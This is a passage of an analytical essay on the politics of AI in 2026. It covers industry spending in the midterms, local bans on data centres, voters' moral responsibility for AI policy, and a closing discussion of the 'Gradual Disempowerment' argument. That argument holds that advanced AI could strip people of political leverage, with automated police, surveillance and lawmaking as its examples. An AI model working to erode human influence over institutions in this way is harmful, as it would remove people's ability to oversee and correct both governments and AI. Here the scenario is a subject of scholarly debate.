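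The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, where few people vote, and then largely stopped spending. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The industry's side seems to have realised that its support could hurt a candidate. Brockman had already cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected.

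Democrats won control of Congress, and some of them promised to investigate technology companies, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Committees can summon executives, so they could make the laboratories explain themselves more fully. Passing a law is harder, because it normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto it. An unpopular industry may therefore still be able to prevent a law that most voters want.

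### How residents stopped data centres

Voters had a more direct effect on data centres. On the same day, voters in 13 states decided 41 local measures restricting data centres and passed 40 of them, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In Alhambra, California, 82% voted for a ban. More than 500 local governments had already approved bans or temporary halts.

Residents have also stopped particular projects. The largest was the Digital Gateway in Virginia, where two companies planned 37 data centres on 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. The county approved it in December 2023 after a 27-hour meeting. A homeowners' association and a battlefield charity sued, and in April 2026 an appeals court ruled that the county had not given the public adequate notice of the vote. Both developers had dropped the project by July, according to Broadband Breakfast's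 *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). Residents were divided, since more than a hundred landowners had agreed to sell.

Texas residents succeeded through a politician who feared losing their votes. Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed data centres, but he announced a halt to new state permits as opposition grew. Diode Ventures then cancelled a project in rural Henderson County, citing his tougher stance, according to *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026). Abbott still lost the election to an opponent who promised a moratorium. In Virginia, Amazon dropped plans for four data centres after local opposition, according to *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

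Most of these people were not voting on the pace of AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A quiet data centre with its own water and electricity might satisfy many opponents, even if a laboratory used it to train a dangerous model.

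Local opposition may still slow frontier AI development a little by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. But a company that one county turns away can try another, and 500 local governments are only about 1% of the counties, towns and cities in the United States. A state moratorium would be harder to avoid, though it would also block data centres unrelated to frontier training.

### Whether voters share responsibility

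The American public is not a group agent. It has opinions only in the sense that most of its members do, and like the unorganised groups that Held and Collins discuss, it has no way to adopt a plan or explain itself. It acts through institutions that can do both. When Alhambra's voters approved their ban on data centres, the city acted, and its voters decided for it. Even then, nobody can say why the city did so, because some voters may have worried about noise and others about extinction.

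Individual voters can share responsibility for what their governments allow. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), the political theorist Avia Pasternak argues that citizens who willingly take part in their state should help pay for the wrongs it commits, even if they are not personally to blame. On this view, American taxpayers, including those who voted for stricter rules, might owe something to foreign victims of a disaster that Washington allowed. Chinese citizens would owe much less for a disaster their government allowed, because they have no real choice about taking part.

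A single vote can do a lot of good, although voters often excuse themselves by saying it makes no difference. Statisticians estimated that a voter in a few closely contested states had about a one in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose one candidate's AI policy would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 340,000 lives on average, so a vote for this candidate in one of those states would be worth about as much as a 3% chance of saving one person's life, which is more good than most people could otherwise do in the time it takes to vote.

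The calculation assumes that the candidates differ on AI and that the voter can tell whose policy is safer, but often neither is true. A voter can't be blamed for failing to choose a policy that no candidate offered, or for misjudging a danger that her government and the AI labs kept secret. She has a better excuse than the officials who knew about the danger, and a much better one than a voter who was well informed and didn't care.

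### When governments stop needing people

All these channels depend on institutions paying attention to the public, and advanced AI might give them less reason to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence without a sudden takeover by AI. They distinguish deliberate control of institutions, such as voting and boycotts, from the less visible influence people have because institutions need their work. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have to serve people to make money. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order.

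If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, states and companies that kept relying on people would fall behind. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often answer less to their people than states that depend on taxing them. A government with automated police and surveillance could also stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems to write the laws and carry them out. As people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in others, because companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. The argument applies to everyone who works, including laboratory employees, who could lose their leverage in much the same way.

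Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account leaves out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the process would reinforce itself but, he says, none in which it would provoke resistance. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. He expects serious social conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will see it coming.

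The events of 2026 support him on this point. Americans blocked data centres and voted out politicians when AI had replaced only a small part of their work. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they argue that resistance becomes harder as people become less necessary. The backlash came from voters whom the state still needs, so it doesn't refute that argument.

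Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, but politicians in democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Norway has also remained democratic while earning a lot from oil, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. People can evidently keep political power after the state stops needing their labour, as long as elections are fair and officials respect the results. But Norway's elections still rely on human judges, soldiers and civil servants who would refuse to help a government that ignored the results. Automating those jobs would remove this safeguard, so a country has a reason to keep people in them even if AI could do the work more cheaply.
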